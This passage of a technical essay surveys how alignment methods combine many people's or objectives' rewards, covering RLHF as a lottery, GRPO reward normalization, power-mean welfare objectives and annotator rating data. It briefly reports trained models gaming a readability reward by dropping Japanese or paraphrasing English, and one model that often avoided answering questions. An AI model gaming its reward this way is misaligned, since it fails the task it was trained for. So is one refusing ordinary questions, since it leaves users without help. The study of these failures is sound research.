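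The experiment probably overstates somewhat how well the method works, since the researchers chose the groups by judgment after seeing some of the data. It also treats ratings as utilities, so a high rating counts the same whether someone really loves a coffee or gives high ratings out of habit. Serving each group its own coffee avoids the conflict over intensity only where groups can be given different options, which a single safety policy for all users rules out. Within a group, a minority with strong preferences can still lose to a majority whose preferences are mild.

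### Monsters and people with serious needs

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that pooled RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as a simple lottery, if utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and the training questions resemble the ones the model will face. For each question, the lottery picks a random annotator and follows that annotator's choice. Someone who supplies a tenth of the labels on every question decides a tenth of the answers, so a utility monster could gain influence by labelling more data but not by having stronger preferences.

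The same theorem explains why the welfare loss can be arbitrarily large when a small group cares strongly about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. In that case, the lottery usually follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, and generally didn't find it. In those choices, a lottery that always follows the chosen person's true preference lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare.

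This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary disagreements. However, the estimates of how strong people's preferences are come from the choices themselves, using the Bradley–Terry model, so someone with a great deal at stake would stand out only by choosing very consistently. People who have urgent needs but rarely take part in annotation wouldn't show up at all.

Siththaranjan and colleagues think a method that counted intensity would serve the low-income students better, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". A utility monster and a student who can't afford college without the grant produce the same comparison data, so pooling comparisons protects a developer against the monster but also discounts the student.

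Telling them apart requires more information about each person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator instead of one can be enough to work out how preferences are distributed in a population. Response times may also help, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. But if developers treat such signals as evidence of intensity, annotators have a reason to fake them, for instance by answering quickly when they hardly care.

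## Training experiments in which the widest-ranging reward dominates

Pairwise comparisons hide most differences in intensity, but adding up separate numerical rewards preserves them, so a reward with a wide range can dominate a narrower one. Researchers have seen this happen when training language models on several rewards at once, such as one for accurate translation and one for readability. None of these rewards represented a stakeholder, so the experiments are indirect evidence about what happens when people's rewards are combined.

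### Group relative policy optimization

The experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. With several rewards, it usually works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. Each reward function scores every answer, and the developer adds up the scores for each answer.
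3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's totals. This gives the answer's advantage.
5. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Step 4 may look like a correction for rewards on different scales, but it divides the whole total by a single number, so each reward's share of the total stays the same. Suppose a model writes four translations, and the more readable ones are less accurate:

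| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| Advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

Training on readability alone would produce exactly the same advantages, so the accuracy scores have no effect. The most accurate answer becomes less likely.

The division also removes information about how close a decision was. In the ten-person example at the start, B beat A by a total of 550 to 546, although nine people preferred A. If a model samples each answer once, B gets an advantage of 1 and A gets −1, just as they would if all ten people strongly preferred B. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss of information with two pass-or-fail rewards. When two answers are compared and one fails both tests, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one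 test or both.

### How spread determines influence

Call the standard deviation of reward i across the sampled answers its spread, σ_i. If the K rewards are independent of each other, we can work out how closely the advantage follows each of them:

1. The variances of independent rewards add up, so the total has a spread of √(σ_1² + … + σ_K²).
2. Reward i varies with the total only through its own contribution, so its covariance with the total is σ_i².
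3. A correlation is a covariance divided by both spreads. Here that is σ_i² / (σ_i · √(σ_1² + … + σ_K²)), which simplifies to σ_i / √(σ_1² + … + σ_K²).
4. Subtracting the mean and dividing by a positive number don't change a correlation, so the advantage has the same correlation with reward i as the total does.

If ten rewards are independent, and one has a spread (standard deviation) of 10 while the other nine have a spread of 1, their total has a spread of √109, or about 10.4. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.96 with the wide reward and 0.10 with each narrow one. If all ten had the same spread, each correlation would be 0.32. Because the squares of the spreads add, it takes 100 independent rewards with a spread of 1 to match one with a spread of 10.

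*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general formula for large groups of answers, which doesn't require the rewards to be independent. The advantage's correlation with reward i is (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ · σ_i), where σ is the spread of the total and X_i is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the nine narrow rewards always rise and fall together, independently of the wide one, the advantage's correlation with each of them increases from 0.10 to 0.67, while its correlation with the wide reward falls to 0.74.

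The formula also shows when training goes from neglecting a narrow reward to lowering it. With two rewards, the narrow one's correlation with the advantage becomes negative once the correlation between the rewards falls below −σ_narrow/σ_wide. If the wide reward has a spread of 3 and the narrow one a spread of 1, the threshold is about −0.33. So when one reward varies much more than the other, a mild conflict between them is enough for training to lower the narrow one.

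### Tests on bandits, translation and instructions

Ichihara and colleagues compared GRPO with two alternatives. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. MO-GRPO, their own method, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately before adding the rewards up. When the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage under MO-GRPO, whatever its original spread.

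The first test compared GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The problem had 50 options and three rewards, whose random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two low-variance rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

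In this test, however, each of the three rewards was highest, on average, for the same option, so they did not really conflict. The noisy reward mainly made that option harder to find, which makes it more like a person who gives erratic scores than a utility monster.

Translation is a better test of a trade-off. The researchers trained three small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for readability (jReadability). GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with the original model's, considering both accuracy and readability.

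| Model and method | Win rate against original model | Readability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 50% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama, GRPO | 35.6% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Llama, Dr. GRPO | 42.6% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 68.8% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Sarashina, original | 50% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 66.0% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Sarashina, Dr. GRPO | 68.4% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 76.8% | 0.76 | 0.69 |

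GRPO raised readability, the reward with the wider spread, and lowered accuracy. Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one case it only paraphrased the English sentence, and the paraphrase scored 0.99 for readability. Qwen, the third model, showed the same trade-off to a smaller degree, with accuracy falling from 0.67 to 0.65. Sampling more answers per prompt didn't help. As the group grew from two answers to six, Sarashina's readability under GRPO rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

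Losing accuracy didn't always make the translations worse overall, since the judge still preferred Sarashina's GRPO translations to the originals. Accuracy also didn't fall in every model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger Qwen model, GRPO improved readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left accuracy at 0.68. A larger Llama model's accuracy still fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57.

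Translation into Chinese gave a more extreme result, probably because the rewards' spreads differed more. In the literary, social-media and speech texts, the standard deviation of the readability score was 11 to 24 times that of the accuracy score. The original Llama model failed to answer in Chinese 14.7% of the time. This rose to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. The similar results for GRPO and Dr. GRPO fit the formula, because skipping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't change the balance between rewards within a group.

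The readability reward's wider spread was one cause of GRPO's failures. Another was that it could reward text in the wrong language. When the researchers added a large penalty for such text, GRPO's failure rate dropped to 1.2%, its accuracy was slightly above the original model's, and it won 71.5% of comparisons, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. This happened even though the readability reward still varied more than the accuracy reward. A dominant reward therefore does much less harm when the answers that score well on it are also good by other standards.

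The last test used general instructions, with one reward from a preference model that tends to favour long answers and another for staying close to a reference length. GRPO increased Llama's preference score from 5.26 to 5.56 but reduced its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left them almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best behaviour when two conflicting rewards both matter, but it could equally be described as a failure to make much progress on either. In the four-translation example, rescaling each reward separately makes the two cancel exactly, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

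All these results come from automatic scores, without human evaluation. The language tests also used only two rewards at a time, so they don't show what happens when one wide reward competes with many narrow ones.

### Later tests of the same problem

Liu and colleagues tested a similar remedy, GDPO, which also rescales each reward within the group but then standardizes the combined result across a whole training batch. They trained a small Qwen model to use software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model used the correct format 76.3% of the time with GRPO, 80.7% with GDPO and 0% with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

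The wider range of one reward may not explain the 0%, because ordinary GRPO adds the same two rewards and balances them the same way within each group. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. Another possible reason is that dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each *prompt* counts. When the answers to a prompt are equally correct and differ only in format, dividing by the small standard deviation of their rewards brings the format signal up to full strength. Without the division, that signal stays weak compared with those from prompts where correctness varies.

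A reward's spread indicates how strongly a single update follows it, but their experiments on mathematics show that how far the reward eventually rises also depends on how easily the model can improve it. The model got one point for a correct answer and one point for staying under a length limit. Under both GRPO and GDPO, it learned to meet the length limit almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. In a larger model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made a difference.

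In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) examine the divisor GRPO uses to scale advantages, which is the standard deviation of the total reward. The variance of the total is the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances, so one large-scale reward can determine most of it. In their example with three rewards, the third reward's variance makes up 91.1% of the sum, even though that reward is only weakly correlated with the other two. GRPO therefore shrinks every advantage in the group mainly because of that one reward.

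CorrGRPO replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations, which don't depend on scale. But it still adds up the original rewards, so each group's advantages are the same as GRPO's except for multiplication by one positive number. In the three-reward example, under both methods, the advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with the third reward and 0.31 with each of the others. Hu and colleagues keep this balance deliberately, to preserve the weights the developer chose.

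CorrGRPO nevertheless performed better than GRPO on most of the paper's tests of coding, tool use and resistance to malicious instructions. A 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 24.1% of held-out LeetCode problems after CorrGRPO training, compared with 15.8% after GRPO and 16.2% after GDPO. These gains may come from changes in the size of the updates and in how much each prompt counts, but they can't come from giving narrow rewards a larger share within each group. They are evidence that the divisor matters for training, but not that CorrGRPO would protect a stakeholder with a narrow reward range.

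### From objectives to people

The same mathematics applies to people only if a developer has a separate reward for each person, scores every sampled answer with all of them and adds the results. Averaging instead of adding makes no difference, because it divides both the totals and their standard deviation by the number of people. If the developer has already pooled everyone's judgments into one reward model, GRPO receives a single score per answer and can't give anybody extra influence at this stage. All these experiments add rewards, which corresponds to a power-mean parameter of p = 1, and a wider range has a different effect at lower values of p.

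Suppose ten people have separate rewards, and one person's scores have ten times the spread of everyone else's. If their opinions are independent, the advantage has a correlation of 0.96 with that person's reward and 0.10 with each of the others, as before. However, people often agree, and nine people who always agree with each other have much more influence than nine who don't. Even so, if those nine want exactly the opposite of what the tenth wants, their combined spread of 9 is smaller than the tenth person's 10. They cancel most of the tenth person's reward, but the division restores what remains to full strength, so the advantage follows that reward perfectly.

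A reward's influence depends on its spread (standard deviation) across the answers the model samples for a prompt, not on its nominal scale. The accuracy and readability scores for Japanese both mostly fell between 0 and 1, yet readability varied two to three times as much across the test texts. Someone who rates all eight sampled answers 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 has no influence on that prompt, while someone who rates half of them 40 and half 60 has a spread of 10. Influence can also shift during training. Once the person with the widest range gives every sampled answer the same score, their spread is zero and the other people's rewards determine the advantage.

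Giving more influence to people whose ratings vary more can hurt people whom the system serves badly. Someone who gives all eight answers a 10 has no more influence than someone who gives them all a 90, even if the first person would have given a very different answer a 100. GRPO can't reinforce an answer the model never produces. A narrow spread may therefore mean that a person has little at stake, that they use only a small part of the scale, or that none of the sampled answers suited them.

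## Training experiments that vary the welfare objective

Adding rewards corresponds to p = 1, where the reward with the widest range tends to dominate. A few researchers have trained or selected policies (rules for choosing actions or answers) under other objectives as well. Their experiments could show whether a high-intensity stakeholder gains as p approaches 1, and whether a hard-to-satisfy one gains as p falls. However, only one of the studies below enlarged a single stakeholder's rewards to test the effect.

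### Policies that cover the whole range of p

Kim and colleagues don't defend any particular p. They look for a small set of policies, called a portfolio, that covers every value from minus infinity to 1. At each p, at least one policy in the portfolio must reach a target fraction of the best achievable power mean, such as 90%. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start at a p so low that the power mean is close to the minimum. For 12 stakeholders and a target of 90%, this is about −24.
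2. Find the best policy for that p.
3. Search for a higher p up to which the same policy still meets the target. A policy's power mean never falls as p rises. So if its score at the lower p is at least 90% of the best achievable score at the higher p, it meets the target at both values and everywhere in between.
4. Find the best policy for the higher p, and repeat until p reaches 1.

The proven limit on the portfolio's size depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards, not on the number of stakeholders. With a target of 90% and a ratio of 100, the limit is almost 90 policies, and with a ratio of 10,000 it is about twice as many. A stakeholder with a very wide reward range could therefore make the choice of p matter more. In practice, none of the portfolios Kim and colleagues built had more than ten policies.

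They tested the method in three environments:

- In a simulated 6-by-6 grid, a taxi serves four routes and earns 30 points for each delivery. The stakeholders are the routes.
- In a simulated disaster, an agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, which differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure.
- In a model based on real data from 2,100 participants in an Indian health programme for mothers, staff can phone only a few of them each week to keep them listening to automated health messages. The stakeholders are social groups, such as age and education brackets.

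In each environment, the algorithm chose from a fixed set of existing policies. Three policies were enough to reach, at every tested p, at least 94% of the best available power mean in the disaster environment, 98% in the health programme and 97% in the taxi environment.

A version of the algorithm that needs less computation always begins with a policy for a very low p, which favours the worst-off. The results for that policy alone show how much the choice of p matters. It reached at least 88.5% of the best available power mean at every tested p in the disaster, 93.8% in the health programme and 66% with the taxi. Favouring the worst-off therefore lowered the average by at most about 12% from the best available in the disaster and 6% in the health programme, but it may have lowered it by a third with the taxi. The taxi results are also the noisiest. A portfolio of eight taxi policies did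 worse than one of three (87% compared with 97%), which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding optimal policies.

The score for a whole population can be good even when one member loses a lot. If 12 clusters had equal utility, one could lose all of its utility and the average would fall by only about 8%. Kim and colleagues therefore also chart the results by group. In the health programme, the three policies in one portfolio affected age and education brackets differently, and in the disaster scenario, different policies favoured different clusters.

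Two of the environments include stakeholders who are hard to satisfy, although Kim and colleagues don't describe them that way. Half of a disaster cluster's reward is the share of its initial need that the agency meets. Fifty units of aid would meet all the need of one cluster of 36 people, but only 5% of the need of another with 74 people. An average should favour giving aid to the first cluster, while a low p should favour the second. But the researchers built their 10,000 candidate policies from six priorities, such as lowest income and highest unmet need, and none of the six put the clusters that needed the least aid first. The candidates may therefore not have included the policies that an average would favour most.

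In the taxi environment, the shortest route is three squares long and the longest is ten. If the taxi drives back and forth on one route at a time, with nothing in its way, it can make 125 deliveries in 1,000 steps on the shortest route or 45 on the longest. The average is highest when the taxi serves only the shortest route. If it served all routes equally, it would make about 19 deliveries on each, or 74 in total, and spend 41% of its time on the longest one. The portfolio results include only the power means, so we can't tell from them whether the trained policies followed this pattern.

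The study's design includes no high-intensity stakeholder. A delivery earns the same on every route, and meeting a cluster's whole need counts the same in every cluster.

### A test with rescaled rewards

The taxi environment is adapted from *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which compared the Nash objective (p = 0) with weighted sums of rewards. The paper's learning algorithm keeps a running total of each stakeholder's rewards. Before each action, it adds each stakeholder's predicted future rewards to their total and chooses the action that gives the highest geometric mean of these totals. It can therefore make up for earlier neglect, like an assistant that buys a household's groceries and keeps track of whose favourite dessert it bought last week.

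When the taxi was trained on a weighted sum, it earned the highest total reward by keeping to the closest routes. Fan and colleagues found no set of weights that led to deliveries on every route. Training for the Nash objective gave the highest geometric mean and the second-highest total. Moving from a sum to the geometric mean helped the routes that were harder to serve, as we'd expect it to help people with low conversion rates.

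Their second environment comes closest to a test with a utility monster. An agent collects gold, gems and swords, which appear and disappear at random, and each type of resource stands for one stakeholder. When all three were worth the same, the agent trained for the Nash objective collected a balanced mixture, while the agent trained on a weighted sum tended to neglect swords. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword to 50, the weighted-sum agent pursued swords and ignored gems, but the Nash agent collected roughly the same mixture as before.

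A stakeholder whose rewards were multiplied many times over gained a great deal under the sum and almost nothing under the geometric mean. This was expected, because the Nash objective needs no common unit, but a learning algorithm might not have achieved it in practice. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected geometric mean in every environment, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

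Their weighted sum wasn't exactly the utilitarian objective, because they had searched for the weights that gave the best geometric mean. The sword experiment also compares only a sum with the geometric mean, so it can't show how much influence the swords would have at p = 0.9, or whether they would lose out at negative p.

### Learning the rewards of several parties

Fan and colleagues knew every stakeholder's reward exactly, whereas a chatbot developer has to estimate rewards from people's choices. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study this problem for a fixed set of parties, which may be individuals or groups. They first circulated the paper in March 2024 and have since revised it. Their method has two stages:

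1. Estimate a separate Bradley–Terry reward for each party from that party's comparisons, together with a range of rewards that would also fit the data. The parties' rewards share some underlying structure, so comparisons from one party help to estimate another's.
2. For each possible policy, calculate the lowest welfare consistent with those ranges. Choose the policy for which this lowest figure is highest.

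The second stage stops the system from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it. Developers can use the method with the utilitarian, Nash or maximin objective.

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best achievable by at most an amount proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per party. Quadrupling the data roughly halves this maximum shortfall. The limit depends on the party whose comparisons provide the least information about the best policy. It holds only if the developer knows which party made each comparison, people answer honestly and the reward model has the right form.

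This guarantee limits how far a learned policy can fall short on the chosen objective. It is not an experimental result, and it doesn't show how well any particular party will do. It also assumes that the parties' preferences are of broadly similar strength, so it doesn't cover a party whose rewards are arbitrarily larger than everyone else's.

An example from the paper shows what such a party could change. Two equally large parties choose among A, B and C. The first gives them rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. All three options have the same average, but the Nash and maximin objectives choose the compromise, B. We can turn the second party into a utility monster by multiplying its rewards by 10, or make it hard to satisfy by dividing them by 10:

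| Second party's rewards for A, B and C | Average | Nash | Nash after adding 1 to every reward | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | tie | B | B | B |
| 0, 5, 10 | C | B | C | B |
| 0, 0.05, 0.1 | A | B | A | B |

Maximizing the average reward gives the monster its favourite, C, and gives the party that is hard to satisfy its least favourite, A. Maximizing the ordinary Nash objective gives B in both cases, but if we first add 1 to everyone's rewards, it gives the same results as maximizing the average.

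Because comparisons don't fix a zero point, Zhong and colleagues add a constant large enough to make every possible reward positive, and they acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies. The wider the widest party's range, the larger the constant has to be, and a large constant brings the geometric mean closer to the average. A developer could thus adopt the Nash objective to limit a high-intensity stakeholder's influence, and then restore much of that influence by adding the constant. (Fan and colleagues also add a constant before taking logarithms, which presumably was small compared with the rewards, since rescaling the swords had little effect.)

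### Flattening high rewards before adding them

Developers can also give high rewards less influence by passing each one through a concave function, whose slope decreases as the reward rises, and then adding the results. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested this with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Their function has a threshold that separates acceptable scores from unacceptable ones. With the settings that worked best, the threshold was 0 and a reward r became

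- ln(1 + r) if r was above 0
- 2r if r was 0 or below.

A score of 9 therefore becomes 2.3, while a score of −9 becomes −18. The upper half is a logarithm, which belongs to the same family as alpha-fairness and corresponds to p = 0. The lower half is a straight line, so it works like a weighted average. A one-point improvement counts the same at −1 as at −100, whereas a power mean with a low p would give much more weight to the worse score.

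If developers applied this function to people's rewards, its effect on someone with a wide range of scores would depend on whether those scores were positive or negative. For someone who scores answers from 0 to 100, the gap between best and worst would shrink from 100 to 4.6. For someone who scores them from −100 to 0, it would grow from 100 to 200. The function would therefore reduce the influence of a stakeholder with enormous gains but double that of one with enormous losses.

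The researchers trained a language model with 2 billion parameters, transforming only the harmlessness reward. Another language model compared its answers with those of a baseline model trained on the plain sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. Since 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, it won about a third of them when ties are included.

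They also tried changing only one half of the function, and in separate runs they transformed the helpfulness reward instead. Some of the settings in those runs do nothing except add a constant to every score:

| Transformation | Harmlessness wins, excluding ties | Helpfulness wins, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness: high scores flattened, low scores doubled | 75% | 52% |
| Harmlessness: high scores flattened only | 88% | 7% |
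| Harmlessness: low scores doubled only | 65% | 60% |
| Helpfulness: 3 added to every score | 75% | 52% |
| Helpfulness: 5 added to every score | 47% | 57% |

Adding 3 to every score doesn't change how the answers compare, so it shouldn't change which model is best. Yet it produced the same win rates as the recommended concave transformation. The most likely explanations are random differences between training runs and effects of the constant on how the algorithm learns. Either way, the main result is only weak evidence that the concave shape helped.

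The second row is also surprising, because flattening high harmlessness scores should make harmlessness matter less relative to helpfulness, but the model became much less helpful. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that it often avoided answering questions. The baseline was also weak. When a user remarked that food is part of culture and asked for other ideas, the baseline gave none and then repeatedly denied being a doctor.

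Even a clear success here would not settle either question about stakeholders, because the two rewards represented qualities of an answer rather than people. Neither reward was deliberately given a wide range or made hard to raise.

### Training that depends on the slowest learner

In the experiments in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), the stakeholders are the learning agents themselves. The agents share two simulated worlds. In one, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many, and in the other, apples grow only if an agent cleans a polluted river. The researchers tested alpha values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which correspond to p = 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

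Lower values of p mostly led to a more equal distribution of apples. In the first world, the agents also collected slightly more apples in total than agents trained to maximize the sum. In the second, this advantage was minimal. Xu and colleagues mainly report the total number of apples and the Gini index, a measure of inequality. Neither measure shows which agent gained. An agent may also have few apples because it spends its time cleaning the river rather than because it is hard to satisfy.

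As p falls, agents with low expected rewards gain influence over each update. Xu and colleagues found that performance got significantly worse when p was negative (alpha above 1), because the objective then depended mostly on the worst learners. If those agents stopped improving, training became unstable. Smaller updates partly solved the problem.

A stakeholder who is hard to satisfy could cause the same trouble for a chatbot. At a low p, that person's reward would influence training the most, even if no answer the model could produce would raise it much. Other people could then lose out while the hard-to-satisfy person gained little.

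### An experiment that would test both predictions

The taxi environment would need only small changes. The experiment would make all four routes the same length and train policies at p = 1, 0.99, 0.9, 0.5, 0, −1 and maximin. It would then repeat the training twice with one route changed, so that each delivery on that route earns 300 points instead of 30 in the first repeat and only 3 in the second. In theory, the taxi should spend more than a quarter of its time on the 300-point route when p is positive and less than a quarter when p is negative. The 3-point route should show the opposite pattern.

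The researchers would have to report the number of deliveries on each route, because a reward of 300 points could come from either one delivery or ten. They should also train every policy several times with different random seeds. Values of p just below 1 matter most for near-utilitarian objectives, because they would show how far p has to fall before the high-reward route loses most of its advantage.

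A chatbot needs a separate test, because everyone gets the same answer. Researchers could fit reward models to ten groups of annotators who disagree, fixing the zero of the scale in advance. They could then stretch one group's rewards tenfold in three ways, adding the extra range at the top of the scale, at the bottom or at both ends. After training at each p, they would score the model's answers with the unstretched rewards and report each group's results separately. Training some models at p = 1 with a constant added to every reward would also help, because differences among those models would show how much of an apparent effect of p could be due to chance in training.

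## What annotation data show about extreme raters

Training experiments can show what a tenfold difference in range would do, but not whether real annotators differ that much. Checking this requires ratings from many people and a record of who gave each one. The available data suggest that people differ considerably in the average score they give and more modestly in how widely their scores vary.

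### Ratings in PRISM

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a set of rated conversations that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 paid online workers born in 75 countries, of whom 1,396 talked with language models. Each person wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, and the person rated two of its answers at each turn. The participants had 68,371 answers to rate, or about 49 each.

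Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because it lets people express how strongly they prefer one answer, which comparisons mostly don't record. But they acknowledge that a slider is harder to use, which adds noise to each person's scores, and that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

A person's range of scores in PRISM also depends on which answers they saw. Scores varied less between two answers from the same model than between the opening answers from different models. The average participant saw only 14 of the 21 models, and participants chose their own topics. So someone whose scores run from 5 to 95 may just have seen one very bad model.

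### Baselines and slopes

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper, used PRISM to estimate how each person converts the quality of an answer into a score. The method has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everybody's pooled preferences, so that each answer gets a single reward.
2. For each person, fit a straight line: score = slope × reward + baseline. A high slope means that the person stretches the scale, a low slope means that they compress it, and a high baseline means that they are generous to every answer.
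3. Move each person's slope and baseline towards the average, and move them further if the person gave few ratings.
4. Use the adjusted lines to predict scores that weren't used to fit them.

Step 3 guards against reading too much into a few scores. The weight on a person's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between people and V is the uncertainty of that estimate. With Raj's figures for PRISM, the method would treat a baseline that looks 30 points above average as about 17 points above if the person gave six ratings and about 27 if they gave 49.

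Among the 1,394 people with at least six ratings, baselines had a standard deviation of about 10.8 points. If they follow a bell curve, about one person in twenty is more than 21 points stricter or more generous than average. That is a large difference on a 100-point scale, but it explains only a small part of the variation in scores:

| Method of prediction | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Same line for everyone | 25.5 |
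| Separate line for each person, without step 3 | 23.7 |
| Separate line for each person, with step 3 | 23.3 |

The full method reduced the error by 8.6%, or by 5.9% in a harder test that held out whole conversations. Adjusting only the baselines reduced it by 7.5% and adjusting only the slopes by 0.7%, so most of the improvement came from knowing which raters are generous and which are strict. Raj also tried the method on PluriHarms, in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were. The full method reduced the error there by 9.7%, but adjusting baselines or slopes alone made the predictions worse, so the small role of slopes in PRISM may not be typical.

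We can make a rough guess at how much the slopes differ, because only one of the 1,394 people had a slope below zero after step 3. If slopes follow a bell curve, the average is about three standard deviations above zero, and someone two standard deviations above the average would have a slope about 1.7 times the average. This is much less than the tenfold differences in the earlier examples.

However, a person's slope depends on whether they agree with the pooled reward model, as well as on their reward range. Suppose the model gives three answers rewards of −1, 0 and 1. A person who scores them 40, 50 and 60 has a slope of 10. Another who scores them 90, 10 and 90 has a slope of zero, although their scores cover 80 points. The method is therefore most likely to miss the intensity of people whose strong preferences differ most from everybody else's. Differences in taste do seem to matter,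 since P-GenRM, which groups people with similar preferences, reduced the error by 8.1% in the harder test, compared with 5.9% for Raj's method.

Raj's method and a single line both predict which of two answers a person prefers with 68.3% accuracy, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of the answers. Raj's method also made predictions worse for 28% of people. Raj warns that moving everyone towards the average may misrepresent people who really are extreme, and recommends checking minority raters separately where they matter to the decision.

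### Influence on an average

Differences in baselines don't affect the comparison between two options' averages when everyone rates both, because the gap between each person's scores stays the same. But people often rate different answers, so an answer can win because generous people happened to rate it. Suppose ten people rate one model and ten others rate another. With PRISM's spread of baselines, the difference in generosity between the groups would typically shift the comparison by about 5 points. With 924 people per model, the average number in PRISM, the shift would be about half a point.

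The same is true of one person with an extreme range. On a scale from 1 to 100, one rater can put two answers at most 99 points apart. That would change the average gap by almost 10 points in a group of ten, but by only 0.1 in a group of 924. So a few extreme raters are unlikely to decide which model has the highest average across PRISM, but they could easily decide which answer wins when only a handful of people rate the answers.

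Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect of group size when they drew random groups of 10 to 100 people and let each group choose the model it rated highest on average. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated lower on average. Extreme raters may not be the cause, since small groups are unreliable even if everyone uses the scale in the same way.

Baselines matter more if a developer uses a lower power-mean parameter, p, which gives low scores extra weight. If two people's typical scores are 39 and 61, about one standard deviation on either side of 50, an extra point for the stricter person counts about 1.6 times as much at p = 0 and 2.4 times as much at p = −1. If the two differ only in how strictly they tend to score, the developer would be giving the stricter person extra weight for a scoring habit.

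### Noise that looks like intensity

A person who scores erratically can have as wide a range of scores as one who cares intensely. For example, a rater with no preferences might think every answer deserves a 50 but give scores with random errors that have a standard deviation of 20 points. Their highest and lowest scores will be about 41 points apart on average after four ratings, and about 90 points apart after 50.

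Random scores can also change the result. In the ten-person example at the start, nine people preferred A by 4 points each. If the tenth has no preference but makes random errors of about 25 points on each answer, B wins about 15% of the time. Over many similar prompts these errors tend to cancel out, but a rater who consistently uses a wide range keeps shifting the average in the same direction.

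The obvious way to tell intense preferences from noisy ratings is to have people rate the same answer again. Someone with intense preferences should give it roughly the same score, while a noisy rater won't. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should make such checks before deciding how to combine people's ratings, because some ratings may not reflect preferences. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone rated the same answer to the same prompt twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 at different times.

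Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning scores from someone with no real opinion, and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. These labels depend on the researchers' judgment. The researchers also chose these cases because the scores were far apart, so we can't use them to estimate how common such swings are.

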